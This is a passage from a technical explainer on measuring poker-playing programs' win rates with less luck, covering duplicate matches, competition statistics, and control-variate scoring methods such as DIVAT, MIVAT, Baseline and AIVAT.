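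The raw results don't quite support that. Partners in a duplicate match have opposite luck, so luck cancels when their results are added but builds up when one is subtracted from the other. The published standard errors imply a standard error of about 1,010 mbb/hand for the gap between the two players. The gap was 1,637 mbb/hand, or 1.6 standard errors, so the second player may just have had the worse cards.

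Claudico and Libratus later played teams of professionals in the same mirrored format.

### Three or more seats

A full duplicate plays every assignment of players to sets of private cards. There are six assignments with three players and 720 with six. Programs can play all six, but playing all 720 with people is infeasible because each assignment needs someone who hasn't already seen the cards.

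The players can instead rotate, so that each holds every set of cards once. Six players then need only six plays of each deal. Rotation keeps the same opponent on the agent's left, which can matter because that opponent usually acts right after the agent, so the organiser should change the seating order between deals.

Davidson and colleagues describe a human competition that used six-person teams in roughly this way. The International Federation of Poker ran it with physical cards at six tables, and staff had to arrange 432 decks in advance for 72 hands. When someone turned over a card too early at one table, the organisers had to discard that hand at all six.

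Duplication is also less effective statistically with more seats. In the three-player limit event of 2011, six-way duplication increased the standard error for five of the nine programs. Entropy's standard error rose by 40%, so its variance almost doubled. Davidson and colleagues suggest that averaging over all six seating orders may not be the best way to combine the results.

The arithmetic shows how this can happen. In a full three-player duplicate, the agent gets each set of cards twice, with only the opponents exchanged. Let *a* be the correlation between two plays with the same cards and *b* the correlation between two plays with different cards. The variance of the six-play average is

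(σ²/6)(1 + *a* + 4*b*)

If every player played each set of cards identically, *a* would be 1 and *b* would be −½, and the luck would cancel completely. But when the agent loses a hand, either opponent may win it, so *b* can be close to zero. With *a* = 0.6 and *b* = −0.1, the variance is 20% higher than for six unrelated hands. With the same *b*, three rotated plays would have a variance of (σ²/3)(1 + 2*b*), which is 20% lower than for three unrelated hands.

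Full duplication can backfire, but Davidson found that it reduced the standard error by 17% to 45% in all 17 matches among the leading three-player programs of 2013.

### The Annual Computer Poker Competition

Programs are ideal for duplicate play, and their main competition used it from 2006. *The 2006 AAAI Computer Poker Competition*, by Littman and Zinkevich, describes that year's limit event. Each match was 1,000 hands, after which the organisers reset the programs and replayed the same cards with the seats reversed. In the bankroll tournament, which went to the program with the largest total winnings, each program played 20 such pairs of matches, or 40,000 hands, against every opponent. In the series tournament, which counted head-to-head wins, each program played six pairs, or 12,000 hands, against every opponent.

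Littman and Zinkevich estimated the standard error from whole pairs of matches. This is safer than using pairs of hands, because when a program learns during a match, its later hands depend on its earlier ones. Resetting the programs prevents this dependence between matches. However, using pairs of matches gives far fewer observations.

Twenty pairs were enough in the bankroll tournament, where the closest result, Hyperborean's win over BluffBot by 51 mbb/hand, was three standard errors above zero. The series tournament had only six pairs per match, so its standard errors are less reliable. They ranged from 8 to 56 mbb/hand for matches of equal length, and part of that spread is surely noise. With six observations, a 95% interval also extends 2.57 standard errors each way instead of 1.96. Hyperborean's win over BluffBot in that tournament, by 115 mbb/hand with a standard error of 38, is still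 significant at the 5% level, with a p-value of about 0.03.

The competition later grew far larger, to hundreds of millions of duplicate hands per event, according to Davidson and colleagues. It also added an instant run-off, in which the program with the lowest total drops out in each round, according to Carnegie Mellon University.

Playing more hands helps only if the cards are new. In 2016 the organisers ran additional matches to separate the top four no-limit programs, but a mistake in the random seeds gave all the additional matches the same sequence of cards. Waugh (2016) told the entrants in *ACPC 2016* that this had left "an effective sample size of two" between the top programs. After someone in the community noticed the error, the organisers played new matches, and the corrected order was statistically significant.

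Even with correct seeds, duplicate play could not always separate the best programs. In the 2017 no-limit bankroll event, Intermission averaged 329.7 mbb/hand against the field and PokerBot5 averaged 327.1, each with a 95% interval of about ±11. Waugh (2017), in *2017 No-limit Hold'em results available*, gives just over 65% confidence in their order and says that settling it would take too many resources. If this figure is one-tailed, as the intervals suggest, 50% would mean no evidence for either order, so the evidence that Intermission was better was weak. A gap of 2.6 mbb/hand would have needed roughly 35 times as many hands to be statistically significant.

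### Comparing programs that differ only late in a hand

A change to a program may affect only part of each hand, which makes it harder to test whether the change is an improvement. In *Endgame Solving in Large Imperfect-Information Games*, Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015) compared two versions of a program. The original looked up every action in a strategy computed beforehand. The new version did the same until the river, the final round of betting, which they called the endgame. It then calculated a more precise strategy for that round. Only about a quarter of hands reached the river. In the rest, both versions played the same strategy, so those hands added noise to the comparison but no information.

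The researchers had both versions play duplicate matches against the same opponents, and counted only the hands in which both versions reached the river. Ideally, they would have stopped each hand at the river and let both versions finish it from there, but the competition's test server did not allow this.

| Opponent | Hands played | Hands in which both versions reached the river | Gain from endgame solving, mbb per counted hand |
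|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean | 600,000 | 173,568 | 87 ± 50 |
| Slumbot | 930,000 | 318,700 | 29 ± 25 |

Both gains are significant at the 95% level, and Ganzfried and Sandholm say that ordinary duplicate scoring would not have distinguished the versions over the same hands. The gains apply only to hands that reach the river. If a quarter of hands do, the gains average about 22 and 7 mbb/hand over the whole game.

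Ganzfried and Sandholm show that counting only hands in which both versions reached the river after the same betting gives a biased result. Suppose one betting sequence occurs 99% of the time and another 1%. If the versions play independently, both follow the common sequence in 98.01% of hands and the rare one in 0.01%. The rare sequence should have 1/99 of the common one's weight, but it gets only 1/9,801. The score would therefore barely reflect an improvement that mattered mostly in rare situations.

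Their proof that the looser rule is unbiased also assumes that the two versions reach the river independently, and with the same cards they don't. If they did, the counts in the table would mean that each version reached the river in more than half of all hands, but Ganzfried and Sandholm report only a quarter. The rule therefore gives extra weight to deals that often reach the river. The bias is probably small here, because the original program chose nearly all its actions without randomness, so most deals would reach the river either both times or not at all.

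Researchers could remove the doubt by scoring every hand that ends before the river as zero and keeping every hand that reaches it, even when only one version does. Both versions play the same strategy before the river, so hands that end earlier contribute the same expected amount to each, provided the opponent doesn't adapt. The difference in average score is therefore an unbiased estimate of the difference in win rate.

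## Subtracting the luck of the cards with control variates

Duplicate play needs a second table and a second player for every person in the match. The alternative is to play each deal once and subtract an estimate of how much the cards helped or hurt. Online poker players already do this for hands where somebody goes all-in.

### Splitting an all-in pot

Once two players have all their chips in the pot, neither can make another decision, and the remaining cards decide who wins. The usual adjustment ignores those cards and gives each player a share of the pot equal to their chance of winning it. Billings and Kan (2006), in *A Tool for the Direct Assessment of Poker Decisions*, write this as

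adjusted result = (chance of winning × pot) − chips paid in

A computer can find the chance by trying every possible combination of the remaining community cards. There are 44 after the turn and 990 after the flop.

Hwang (2011), in *The Problem With All-In EV (All-In Luck)*, gives an example with $200 stacks. A player with an ace and a king goes all-in on the flop against a pair of jacks, and the pot is $403. An ace on the river wins the player $203. But the player had a 49.596% chance of winning, which is worth $199.87 of the pot, so the adjusted result is a loss of 13 cents.

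Some players reduce this luck by agreeing to "run it" several times. The dealer deals the remaining community cards *n* times without returning any to the deck, and each run decides 1/*n* of the pot. *Variance reduction in Texas hold'em and in video poker* (2024) shows that this leaves each player's average winnings unchanged and cuts the variance to less than 1/*n* of what it was. The variance falls this far because the cards that win one run are no longer available for the next, so a win makes another win slightly less likely. With one card to come, running it 44 times would use up the deck and give each player exactly the adjusted share.

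The adjustment is exact only if nobody can bet again. In another of Hwang's examples, a player with two aces goes all-in on the flop against two opponents who still have chips, one with two kings and the other with two nines. The player with nines calls a bet on the turn only if a third nine has come. When that player folds, poker-tracking software doesn't know what they held and gives the aces a 91.6% chance against the kings alone. When a nine comes, all three hands are visible and the software uses 82.9%. The software's estimates average about 91.2%, but the aces actually win only 87.0% of the time. Using 82.9% every time would also be wrong, because the player with nines sometimes folds a hand that would have won.

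Most hands never reach an all-in. In the earlier hand, the agent with the king and queen lost 1,000 chips to an unlucky river card, and the all-in adjustment would not change that result.

### The general formula

A control variate is a quantity with a known average that tends to move with the result. If *v* is the raw result of a hand and *w* is the control variate, the corrected result is

*v* − *c*(*w* − E[*w*])

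where E[*w*] is the average of *w* and *c* is a constant. The bracket averages zero, so the correction leaves the expected result unchanged whatever *c* is. The adjustment for a pair of aces described earlier has this form, with *w* equal to 1 when the agent holds aces and 0 otherwise, and *c* equal to 2,210 mbb.

The choice of *c* affects the variance, which is

Var(*v*) + *c*²Var(*w*) − 2*c* Cov(*v*, *w*)

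This is smallest when *c* = Cov(*v*, *w*)/Var(*w*), and the remaining variance is then

(1 − ρ²)Var(*v*)

where ρ is the correlation between *v* and *w*. The variance ratio is therefore 1/(1 − ρ²). A correlation of 0.5 saves only a quarter of the hands, while cutting the number by a factor of ten takes a correlation of about 0.95. If *c* is more than twice its best value, the correction adds noise instead of removing it.

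### Correcting for a card

To apply this to a card, the scorer needs a value function, which is a guess at how much the player can expect to win from a given point in a hand. Call the guess *u*. The scorer works out *u* for every card that could have come, takes the average, and adds this correction to the player's result:

E[*u*] − *u*(observed)

A lucky card has a higher value than average, so the correction is negative. An unlucky card gives a positive correction.

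In the king-queen hand, suppose the guess is that the agent loses 1,000 chips if one of the five bad river cards comes and wins 500 otherwise. The average guess is (39 × 500 − 5 × 1,000)/44, or about 330 chips. The river was a bad card, so the correction is 330 + 1,000 = 1,330 chips, and the agent's result changes from −1,000 to +330. If a harmless card had come and the agent had won 500, the correction would have been −170 and the corrected result would also have been +330.

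The correction averages zero even if the guess is poor. If card *e* comes with probability *p*(*e*), the average correction is

Σ *p*(*e*)(E[*u*] − *u*(*e*)) = E[*u*] − Σ *p*(*e*)*u*(*e*) = E[*u*] − E[*u*] = 0

Zinkevich, Bowling and colleagues (2006), in *Optimal Unbiased Estimators for Evaluating Agent Performance*, proved this for whole hands, in which players act between one deal and the next. The players' strategies affect how often a hand reaches a particular point, but not the probabilities of the next card. The correction therefore averages zero at each point, and so does the sum of all the corrections in a hand. The scorer doesn't need to know how either player chooses their actions.

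The proof requires correct card probabilities and a value function fixed in advance. The value the function assigns to a card also can't depend on what happened after that card was dealt. For example, if the scorer used the actual river betting to value the river card that was dealt, but a rule of thumb to value the other 43 possible cards, the corrections might not cancel.

A toy game shows the effect of a bad guess. A card adds or subtracts 10 points with equal probability, and independent noise adds or subtracts another 2. The variance of the score is 10² + 2² = 104.

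| Guess for the card | What remains of the card's effect | Variance | Variance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| no correction | ±10 | 104 | 1 |
| ±8 | ±2 | 8 | 13 |
| ±10 | 0 | 4 | 26 |
| ±25 | ±15, in the opposite direction | 229 | 0.45 |

A guess of ±8 cuts the number of hands a match needs by a factor of 13, while a guess of ±25 more than doubles it, though the average is still right. Setting *c* to 0.4 would correct the ±25 guess, because 0.4 × 25 is 10.

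Even a perfect guess leaves a variance of 4. Zinkevich and colleagues proved that if the value function equals the true expected result at every point, no other unbiased scoring rule that relies on the same known probabilities has a lower variance. A guess that is nearly right in the most common situations gets close to this minimum. In a match against people, the true values depend on how those people play, so nobody can calculate them and researchers have had to find good approximations.

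### DIVAT: a value function built by experts

Billings and Kan built their tool for two-player limit hold'em. An earlier tool from the same group compared each decision with the best one the player could have made if all the cards had been face up. This was unfair because a player with the second-best possible hand should usually bet it, but would be penalised whenever the opponent held the best one. The comparison also favoured cautious players, who reach the last round with a doubtful hand less often.

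The new tool, DIVAT (the Ignorant Value Assessment Tool), compares the player's actual betting with a baseline, a straightforward way of playing the hand without bluffs or traps. The baseline depends on the hand's rank, on a scale from 0 to 1. Before the river, a hand ranked 0.58 is strong enough to bet, and one ranked 0.825 is strong enough to raise. After each betting round, DIVAT calculates how much the player can expect to win given the chips actually bet, then subtracts what the player could have expected after the baseline betting. The sum of these differences is the player's score for the hand.

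In Billings and Kan's example, Alfred has an ace and a king and Betty has a seven and a six. The flop gives Alfred a pair of kings, and he bets and raises while he is ahead. After the turn, Betty can win with only four of the 44 remaining cards, but she calls a bet that the honest line would have folded to. One of the four comes on the river and gives her a straight. Alfred loses 11 BB, but his score is positive:

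| Betting round | Alfred's chance of winning | Alfred's score (BB) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the flop | 60% | +0.21 |
| Flop | 76% | +0.53 |
| Turn | 91% | +0.73 |
| River | 0% | 0.00 |

He scores nothing for the river because he bet and then called a raise, which is how the honest line plays his cards. The total is +1.46 BB. This simple version values each position as if there were no more betting. A better version, which plays out the rest of the hand along the honest line for every possible card, gives +1.19 BB. The proof by Zinkevich and colleagues covers this second version.

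DIVAT works well in limit hold'em. Billings and Kan found that it cut the variance by a factor of 4.3 to 7.5 in matches between programs and in one match against a professional. In a test by Zinkevich and colleagues, an expert used a strategy already known to beat a particular program. After 500 hands, the raw results gave a p-value of 0.23, while the DIVAT scores gave one below 0.0001. White and Bowling later wrote that DIVAT cuts the number of hands needed by a factor of nine, which is more than either earlier group found.

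DIVAT and duplicate play remove much of the same luck, so combining them helps less than their separate effects would suggest. In a match between the programs PsOpti4 and PsOpti6, DIVAT alone had a variance ratio of about 6, duplicate play alone had a ratio of about 4 for the same number of hands, and the two together reached about 8.

The adjusted scores can still be too noisy for the conclusions people want to draw from them. In a match published in 2003, the professional Gautam Rao beat a program by 48 mbb/hand over 7,030 hands. DIVAT reduced his win rate to 11 mbb/hand, with a standard error of about 25 mbb/hand, so the match doesn't establish that Rao was the better player. Billings and Kan also saw signs in the scores that he was learning to exploit the program as the match went on, but this apparent learning may be partly noise.

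Billings and Kan also broke the scores down by betting round. Rao lost about 80 mbb/hand before the flop, apparently because he folded too often, and gained 74 on the flop. The breakdown can help a player find a weakness, but it depends on the honest line that Billings and Kan chose. The proof guarantees only that the total is right on average.

DIVAT requires a record of every card, including folded cards. It also took a lot of expert work to design, and it was designed for only one form of poker.

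### MIVAT: learning the value function from old hands

White and Bowling replaced most of that expert work with a calculation. Their method, MIVAT (the Informed Value Assessment Tool), starts by splitting a player's result into three parts:

result = position + skill + luck

Position is the value of the seat before the deal. Skill is the sum of the changes in the value function when a player acts, and luck is the sum of the changes when cards are dealt. The corrected result is the raw result minus the luck. Guo and colleagues use nearly the same definitions of luck and skill.

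White and Bowling needed a value function that minimized the variance of the corrected results. They described each position with a few numbers, such as the strength of each player's hand and the chance of winning the pot, multiplied by the size of the pot. The value function is a weighted sum of these numbers. For each number, they calculated how much the cards dealt in a hand raised or lowered it, compared with its average over all the cards that could have come. Each of these changes is a control variate with an average of zero. The best weights then come from an ordinary linear regression of the players' results on the changes, which has an exact solution.

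For the two-player games, they fitted the weights on 450,000 hands and measured the variance on 50,000 others. Keeping the two sets separate matters, and Kim and Sandholm (2026) insist in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* that researchers fix the value function before seeing the hands they want to score.

| Game | Players in the test hands | Reduction in standard deviation | Variance ratio |
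|---|---|---|---|
| Two-player limit | a program against people | 62% | 6.8 |
| Two-player no-limit | programs | 23% | 1.7 |
| Six-player limit | programs | 18% | 1.5 |

The 62% comes from a version that included DIVAT's own value function among its inputs. An earlier version without it reached 58%, and DIVAT alone reached 61%. In two-player limit poker, a value function learned from old hands was therefore at best slightly better than the one experts had designed. MIVAT's advantage is that it also works in games for which nobody had built a value function.

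The weights also carried over quite well to other players. When White and Bowling fitted them to hands between programs and then used them to score the matches against people, the standard deviation was only 4% higher than with weights fitted to similar matches against people.

The gains in no-limit are much smaller, and the variance ratio of 1.7 is roughly what duplicate play achieves. White and Bowling suggest that the players' strategies may have been more variable, or that the inputs to the value function contained too little information about the betting. The second explanation seems likely to account for much of the difference. A flop that gives one player three kings and the other three sevens may decide a pot that grows to 400 BB. But if the pot is only 5 BB at the flop, a value function that multiplies the chance of winning by the current pot will measure only a little luck in those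 cards.

In the six-player game, White and Bowling left out the chance of winning the pot because it took too long to compute. They also had no input for the positions of the players still in the hand, so better inputs could probably improve on 18%.

### Baseline: letting another program play the same cards

In Davidson and colleagues' Baseline method, any available program plays the cards from the match against itself, and its result in the agent's seat becomes the control variate. If the agent lost heavily and the program also loses heavily with the same cards, the agent probably had bad luck. The method doesn't require designing a value function.

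Suppose the program loses an average of 800 chips when it plays the king and queen against the eight and seven. With *c* equal to 1, the agent's loss of 1,000 becomes a loss of 200. Davidson and colleagues had the program play each deal 50 times and took the average, because its own random choices would otherwise add noise.

The control variate's average must be known, and here it is zero by symmetry because one copy of the program wins what the other loses and each seat is equally likely to get the good cards. The average is no longer zero if the agent always has the same position, because the dealer's advantage then affects the program's results too. Davidson and colleagues estimated *c* from the same hands they scored, which introduces a bias that shrinks as the match gets longer. Organisers could avoid this bias by taking *c* from earlier matches.

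Baseline did best in three-player limit hold'em. In the 2011 competition, it reduced the standard error for all nine programs by 22% to 50%, whereas full duplicate play increased it for five of them. In two-player no-limit, Baseline's reductions ranged from less than 1% to 19%, and duplicate play did better in every match.

The control program can play the same cards very differently from the players in the match. In one no-limit match, a program called POMPEIA lost almost 18 BB per hand, far more than it would have lost by always folding. Duplicate play reduced the standard error by 33%, because POMPEIA played both hands of each deal. Baseline reduced it by at most 8%, because a more sensible program playing against itself would rarely build the same pots. Using three control programs at once barely helped, because their results on a given deal were too similar.

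Baseline has an advantage in matches against people because it can score each person separately. Davidson and colleagues applied it to four professionals' results from two no-limit matches of 1,000 hands per player, and reduced the standard errors by 18% to 35%. For the professional who lost 1,598 mbb/hand while a partner broke even, the interval narrowed from ±1,340 to about ±1,090.

### Luck in the players' own choices

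Burch and colleagues point out that none of these methods deals with the luck in players' choices of action. MIVAT counts any change in value that follows an action as skill, even if the player chose the action at random.

In Kuhn poker, suppose the agent has the jack and the opponent has the queen. If both check, the agent loses one chip. If the agent bluffs, it wins one chip when the opponent folds and loses two when the opponent calls. Correcting for the cards shifts all three results by the same amount, so they still differ by up to three chips. AIVAT removes some of this spread by correcting for the agent's own choices as well as the cards.

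## AIVAT: correcting for the agent's own random choices

AIVAT corrects for the cards and the agent's choices, and also averages each hand over the private cards the agent could have held. Burch and colleagues proved that the resulting score is still unbiased, no matter how the opponent plays.

### Averaging over the agent's possible cards

*Strategy Evaluation in Extensive Games with Importance Sampling* (Bowling, Johanson and colleagues, 2008) introduced the averaging, which Burch and colleagues call imaginary observations. An opponent can't see the agent's private cards, so they would have acted with the same probabilities whatever those cards were. The scorer can therefore use one hand to work out what would have happened in many other hands that differ only in the agent's cards.

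Take the Kuhn poker strategy from earlier, in which the agent always bets the king and bets the jack one time in three, and suppose the opponent has the queen. The agent bets the jack, the opponent calls, and the agent loses two chips. The opponent would have been just as likely to call if the agent had held the king. The jack and the king were equally likely before the bet, but the agent bets the king three times as often. Given the bet, the probability of a king is therefore 3/4, and the score for the hand is

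¾ × 2 + ¼ × (−2) = +1 chip

The score would also have been +1 if the agent had held the king, so the luck of the agent's own card no longer affects the score.

The weight of each possible holding is the probability that the agent receives it, multiplied by the probability that the agent would take the observed actions with it. The opponent's probabilities would multiply every weight by the same factor, so they cancel and the scorer doesn't need to know them. On the river in Texas hold'em, the opponent's two cards and the five public cards leave 45 others, so the agent has 990 possible holdings.

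Bowling and colleagues also used imaginary folds. If the agent called a bet, the scorer can calculate exactly what the agent would have lost by folding, and can include that result with a weight that depends on how often the agent folds in that situation.

They tested both ideas on a million hands of limit hold'em between two programs, S2298 and PsOpti4. Averaging over the agent's cards reduced the per-hand standard deviation only from 5,103 to 4,213 mbb, because it doesn't correct for luck in the opponent's cards or the public cards. Imaginary folds alone didn't reduce it at all. Combining both ideas with a simplified version of DIVAT reduced it to 1,778 mbb, compared with 2,891 for the simplified DIVAT alone. The combination had about one-eighth the variance of the raw results.

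The same method can score a program that never played. Bowling and colleagues evaluated a third program, CFR8, by reweighting S2298's hands according to how likely CFR8 was to have played them. Reweighting alone gave a standard deviation of 62,543 mbb, too large to be useful in practice. Averaging over the private cards reduced this to 8,518, and adding the imaginary folds and the card correction reduced it to 2,514, about half the standard deviation of S2298's own raw results. But the estimate can be biased if S2298 never takes some action that CFR8 would take, because S2298's hands then contain no evidence about that action.

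### Treating the agent's choices like cards

If the scorer knows the agent's probabilities, a random action is no different from a random card. In the king-queen hand, the agent checked the turn. Suppose its strategy was to bet 70% of the time and check 30%. The scorer guesses that the agent wins an average of 400 chips in the hand after a bet and 330 after a check, where 330 is the average over the possible river cards calculated earlier. The average guess before the choice is

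0.7 × 400 + 0.3 × 330 = 379 chips

The correction is the average guess minus the guess for the action taken, which is +49 for a check and −21 for a bet. Weighted by the agent's probabilities of checking and betting, these average zero, because 0.3 × 49 equals 0.7 × 21. The correction for the unlucky river raised the agent's result from −1,000 to +330, and the correction for the check raises it to +379. If the agent had bet and finished with a card-corrected result of +400, it would also have scored +379.

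Bad play still lowers an agent's score after the correction. If betting really is worth 70 chips more than checking, an agent that always bets has an average guess of 400, while one that checks 30% of the time has an average of 379. The second agent loses 21 chips on every such hand, instead of 70 chips on 30% of them and nothing on the rest.

The Kuhn poker example shows how this correction works with the averaging. The opponent has the queen and checks if the agent checks.

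| Hand | Raw result | After averaging over the agent's cards | After also correcting for the agent's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| King, bet, call | +2 | +1 | +⅓ |
| King, bet, fold | +1 | +1 | +⅓ |
| Jack, bet, call | −2 | +1 | +⅓ |
| Jack, bet, fold | +1 | +1 | +⅓ |
| Jack, check, check | −1 | −1 | +⅓ |

The agent bets two-thirds of the time and checks one-third, so the average value before it chooses is ⅔ × 1 − ⅓ × 1 = ⅓. A bet gets a correction of −⅔ and a check gets +4/3.

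The opponent's choice between calling and folding no longer affects the score either, although the scorer made no correction for it. A fold earns the agent one chip with either card, and a call earns it one chip on average, because the agent bluffs exactly often enough to make the opponent indifferent. Without the averaging, that choice would change the score by three chips whenever the agent had the jack.

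### The full formula

Burch and colleagues write the score of a finished hand *z* as a base value plus a sum of corrections:

AIVAT(*z*) = [Σ π(*z*′) *v*(*z*′)] / [Σ π(*z*′)] + Σ *k*(*H*)

The two sums in the fraction run over all *z*′ in a set *W*, and the last sum runs over every set *H* that the hand passes through. Each correction is

*k*(*H*) = [Σₐ Σₕ π(*h*·*a*) *u*ₕ(*a*)] / [Σₕ π(*h*)] − [Σₕ π(*h*·*a*₀) *u*ₕ(*a*₀)] / [Σₕ π(*h*·*a*₀)]

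| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *v*(*z*) | the agent's raw result in the finished hand *z* |
| *h* | a state: all the cards and actions up to some point in a hand |
| *a*, *a*₀ | a possible choice (an action or a card), and the one that actually occurred |
| *h*·*a* | the state after choice *a* in state *h* |
| π(*h*) | the probability of all the choices leading to *h* that have known probabilities, meaning the cards and the agent's actions |
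| *u*ₕ(*a*) | the value function's guess at the agent's result after choice *a* in state *h* |
| *H* | a set of states that differ only in the agent's private cards, at a point where the next choice has known probabilities |
| *W* | the observed finished hand and all those that differ from it only in the agent's private cards |

The first fraction in *k*(*H*) is the average guess before the choice, and the second is the average guess after it. Both average over the cards the agent could have held. The second gives more weight to the cards with which the agent would most often have made that choice, just as a bet made the king more likely in the Kuhn hand.

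Each set *H* must satisfy two conditions. The opponent's actions must contribute the same probability to every state in *H*, whatever strategy the opponent uses. And no state in *H* may come before another, so that a hand passes through each set at most once. A choice that is impossible in some of the states, such as dealing a card the agent already holds, has probability zero there.

A scorer who knows only the card probabilities cannot average over private cards, because any player's actions might depend on them. AIVAT is then the same as MIVAT, with a single state in each set, the raw result as the base value, and corrections of E[*u*] − *u*(observed) for the cards alone.

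### A hand of Leduc hold'em

Burch and colleagues illustrate the method with a hand of Leduc hold'em, a small poker game that researchers invented for experiments. The deck has two jacks, two queens and two kings. Each player puts in one chip and receives one private card. A round of two-chip bets follows, then one public card, then a round of four-chip bets. A player whose card pairs the public card wins. If neither player has a pair, the higher card wins.

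The agent has the queen of spades and the opponent has the king of spades. Both check. The public card is the jack of hearts. The agent checks, the opponent bets four chips, and the agent calls and loses five in total.

The base value comes from the four cards the agent could have held. The other king would have tied, either queen would have lost five chips, and the other jack would have won five. Suppose the agent checks twice and then calls with probability 0.2 if it has the king, 0.3 with each queen and 0.2 with the jack. Each card is equally likely in the deal, so the base value is

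(0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × (−5) + 0.3 × (−5) + 0.2 × 5) / 1.0 = −2 chips

The corrections need a value function, and the guesses below are invented for illustration. Each is an average over the agent's possible cards.

| Event | Guess before | Guess after | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent gets the first seat | 0.0 | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| The opponent receives the king of spades | −0.1 | −1.0 | +0.9 |
| The agent checks | −1.0 | −1.2 | +0.2 |
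| The opponent checks | −1.2 | −0.8 | none |
| The jack of hearts comes | −0.8 | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| The agent checks | −0.5 | −0.6 | +0.1 |
| The opponent bets | −0.6 | −0.7 | none |
| The agent calls | −0.7 | −2.0 | +1.3 |

The first row covers the seat because the players take turns in each one, and Burch and colleagues treat the seat as another random event. The agent's own card has no row because the averaging already accounts for it.

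The last row shows how the scorer gets a guess before a choice. Suppose the agent, facing the bet, folds 40% of the time and loses one chip, calls 50% of the time for an average of −2, and raises 10% of the time, always with the jack, for an average of +7. The weighted average is −0.4 − 1.0 + 0.7 = −0.7. The agent called, which had the worst average of the three actions, so the correction is positive.

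The jack of hearts gets a negative correction even though it didn't help the agent's queen. It was slightly good for the agent on average, because it could have given the agent a pair and because it wasn't the second king, which would have paired the opponent's card. This row also shows how AIVAT differs from simply adding imaginary observations to MIVAT. The simpler combination uses only cards the agent could still have held at the end of the hand, which excludes the jack of hearts. AIVAT includes that jack in the average before the public card, because the agent could have held it at that point.

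The corrections add up to +2.3, so the agent's score is −2.0 + 2.3 = +0.3 chips, compared with a raw result of −5. The opponent's two actions changed the guess by +0.4 and −0.1, which also add up to +0.3, because every other change has cancelled out.

### Why the score is right on average

The proof considers one set *H* at a time. Let *q* be the probability that the opponent makes all the choices leading to *H*. This probability is the same for every state *h* in *H*, so the full probability of reaching *h* is *P*(*h*) = *q*π(*h*). Multiplying the top and bottom of both fractions by *q* leaves them unchanged and replaces every π with *P*.

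The first fraction's denominator, Σₕ *P*(*h*), is the probability that a hand passes through *H*, so the fraction's average contribution over all possible hands is its numerator, Σₐ Σₕ *P*(*h*·*a*) *u*ₕ(*a*). The second fraction's denominator for a particular choice *a*, Σₕ *P*(*h*·*a*), is the probability that a hand passes through *H* and continues with *a*, so its average contribution for that choice is again its numerator. Adding these numerators over all the choices gives the same total, so the average difference between the two fractions is zero for every *H*.

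The same cancellation works for the base value. A hand ends in *W* with probability Σ *P*(*z*′), so the average contribution of *W* is Σ *P*(*z*′) *v*(*z*′). Adding up the contributions of all the sets gives the average raw result over every possible hand, which is the true win rate. The argument holds regardless of how good the guesses are or how the opponent plays.

The variance depends on both. If the value function is perfect, the value after one choice equals the average value before the next one. If the scorer also knows the opponent's strategy, it can correct for every choice in the hand, and all the intermediate values cancel. In the Leduc table, the leftover +0.3 would disappear and the agent would score exactly zero, the value at the start. Every other hand would get the same score, so a single hand would be enough to measure the true win rate. Li and colleagues checked this on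 200 hands of Leduc hold'em with exact values and corrections at every point. No score differed from the true average by more than about 10⁻¹⁵ chips, which is rounding error.

In practice, anyone who could calculate perfect values for both players would already know the win rate and wouldn't need a match.

### What the scorer needs

The scorer must have the true action probabilities of at least one player. For a program, these are the probabilities it actually drew its actions from. Wrong probabilities can produce a precise but false result. In the Kuhn example, suppose the agent really bluffs with the jack half the time, but the scorer assumes it does so a third of the time. The score would still be ⅓ in every hand, but the true average is ¼ if the opponent always calls and ½ if the opponent always folds. Because the scores have no spread, the confidence interval would not reveal the error.

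Without these probabilities, the scorer can only use MIVAT and loses much of the variance reduction. Kim and Sandholm didn't have access to Pluribus's strategy, and MIVAT reduced the standard error of Pluribus's published results only from 88 to 85 mbb/hand. The original experimenters had the strategy and reached 25 mbb/hand with a version of AIVAT. The value functions also differed, so the missing probabilities may not explain the whole gap.

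The known strategy can also be the opponent's. An organiser who tests an unknown agent against a program with known action probabilities can average over the cards the program could have held and correct for its choices. This gives the program's score, and reversing the sign gives the agent's, because one player wins what the other loses.

As with DIVAT, the scorer also needs a record of every card, including folded ones. The opponent's cards determine what the agent could have held and what each of its possible hands would have won. A computer running the match can save this record without revealing it to the players.

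Bowling and colleagues measured what happens when folded cards stay hidden. They applied the simplified DIVAT correction only when both hands were visible at the end, and otherwise used the raw result. When they also averaged over private cards, the estimate was off by 96 ± 12 mbb/hand, almost twice the win rate a professional hopes for. The corrections no longer averaged zero because the scorer applied them only when nobody later folded. Averaging over private cards without this correction was off by only 5 ± 13 mbb/hand, so it may have had little or no bias in practice, but it was no longer guaranteed to be unbiased.

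Li and colleagues give a general condition that rules out this mistake. The scorer must decide whether to correct for a choice before seeing how that choice turned out. A scorer who later drops a correction because it looks strange breaks the condition, even if every probability is right.

As with MIVAT, the scorer must also fix the value function in advance, although the function can learn from earlier hands during a match.

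### Results between programs

Burch and colleagues first tested AIVAT in Leduc hold'em, where they could calculate the true win rate. They ran two tests and scored 100,000 hands with AIVAT in each. In the self-play test, both players used the same near-equilibrium strategy, which also supplied the value function. In the other, one player kept this strategy while the opponent called or raised at random.

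| Scoring method | Standard deviation in self-play (chips) | Variance ratio | Standard deviation against the random opponent (chips) | Variance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw result | 3.513 | 1 | 5.761 | 1 |
| MIVAT | 2.327 | 2.3 | 4.412 | 1.7 |
| MIVAT with imaginary observations | 1.928 | 3.3 | 4.295 | 1.8 |
| AIVAT, agent's strategy known | 0.006 | about 300,000 | 1.437 | 16 |
| AIVAT, both strategies known | 0.004 | about 870,000 | 1.782 | 10 |
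| AIVAT, only the opponent's strategy known | not reported | – | 2.983 | 3.7 |

Self-play is the best possible case for AIVAT, because the value function described the players almost perfectly. When both strategies were known, a small amount of variance remained, which Burch and colleagues attribute to noise in calculating the values.

They were surprised that knowing one strategy worked nearly as well as knowing both. The Kuhn example offers an explanation. At an equilibrium, the opponent randomizes only between actions that are equally good against the agent's whole range of possible cards. Once the scorer averages over those cards, the opponent's random choices hardly change the score, so correcting for them makes little difference.

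The random opponent made many bad calls and raises that affected the score. The value function misjudged their consequences because it assumed equilibrium play for the rest of the hand. When both strategies were known, the scorer also corrected for the opponent's choices using these poor estimates, which added noise. This probably explains why the standard deviation was higher than when only the agent's strategy was known.

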